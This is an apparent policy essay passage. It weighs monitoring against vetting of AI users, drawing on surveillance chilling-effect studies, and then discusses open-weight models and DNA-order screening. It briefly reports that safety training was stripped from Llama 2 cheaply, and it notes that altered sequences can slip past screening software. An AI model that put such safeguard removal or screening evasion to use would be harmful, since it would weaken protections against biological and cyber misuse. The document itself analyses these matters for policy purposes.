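People may also avoid lawful questions because they know someone is keeping a record. The best-known evidence comes from comparing what people looked up before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from large internet companies.

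Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly page views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", taken from a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and measures the jump between them.

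Views had been rising before the revelations. Afterwards they fell by nearly 30%, and the trend turned downwards. Penney did not find the same pattern in comparison groups of other articles, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is a less likely explanation.

The 30% figure may still be too high. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some decline would have followed anyway. With only 48 articles, a few big news stories can also change the total. Wikipedia's public page counts at the time largely left out mobile readers, so the counts fell as people switched from computers to phones. The comparison articles correct for this only if their readers switched at the same rate.

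In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is over time, to study 282 terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government and how embarrassing it would be if others found out about the search. The ratings let them test whether searches for sensitive terms fell more than searches for harmless ones.

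The study found that searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. A later version covered 41 countries and again found declines.

This design is better than Penney's in some ways, because it covers more terms and grades their sensitivity. Its main weakness is its data, which come from Google Trends and show relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so a term's score can fall because people are searching more for other things. Some users may also have moved to search engines that promise not to track them and kept searching for the same things there.

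Both studies support the claim that publicity about surveillance reduces lawful curiosity, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain, which matters when choosing between recording users and vetting them. Recording would probably do less harm than a vetting scheme that refused 10% of honest applicants if it reduced lawful questions about computer security by 2%, but more if it reduced them by 30%.

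Chatbots could have a larger or smaller effect than search engines. People tell a chatbot more about themselves, so they have more to hide, but many don't realise who can see what they write. In a 2025 study, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Some mistakenly believed that the health privacy law covering licensed therapists also protected their chats. People who believe this have little reason to censor themselves. The study was small and relied on interviews, so it can't show how often users decide not to ask a question.

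Providers have the data for a better test. The 2025 court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations made news but did not apply to Enterprise accounts. OpenAI could use automated topic counts to compare how often Enterprise and other users asked about subjects such as illness or crime before and after the news. The comparison would be imperfect because people use work accounts for different things, but it would measure chatbot use directly.

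A provider that publicises its monitoring will deter some attackers, but it will also deter some frightened or embarrassed people from asking legitimate questions. If it says little about the monitoring, it will deter neither group and its users will be less well informed. Clear limits on who can read the records, and for what purposes, might reassure lawful users more than attackers, because only attackers would still expect to be caught.

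### Models that anyone can download

Neither vetting nor recording works on a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model privately. According to Toh and Jain, once someone has a copy, the developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

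The safeguards inside such a model offer little protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing costs. This is why the NTI framework would allow open release only for biological tools at its lowest risk level.

Open models matter more because they are not always much weaker than the ones companies control. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that users can narrow the gap by giving a model more computing power when it answers, so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They warn that malicious users may turn to open models instead of trying to get past a company's safeguards.

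The harm model can include this possibility. Suppose half of the people stopped by either approach switch to an open model, with which they can do 60% of the harm they had planned. Then 30% of the prevented harm would happen anyway. In the earlier example, vetting would leave $51 million of harm instead of $30 million, and monitoring would leave $72 million instead of $60 million. Vetting would still do better than monitoring if it admitted fewer than 60% of malicious users, because switching reduces the benefit of both approaches by the same proportion. But both would prevent less harm while placing the same burden on lawful users, and the case for either gets weaker as open models improve.

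Open weights also have benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model on its own computers so that no provider holds its patients' data. Toh and Jain would therefore keep less capable models open and restrict only the most powerful. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US government could use research funding or export controls to keep the most dangerous biological tools off the open market, though they accept that this would only slow the tools' spread.

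There is another chance to stop a biological attack after someone has used an open model. A virus design is harmless until somebody makes the virus, and many people would have to order the DNA from a company. US guidance from 2024 tells these companies to check both the order and the customer. The checks work whichever model produced the design, unless the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't do them, or alters the sequence so that the screening software misses it.

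Cybersecurity has no equivalent stage, since an attacker can run malicious code as soon as a model has written it. The main protection is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos, but early access only helps if they install the patches before open models can find the same flaws.
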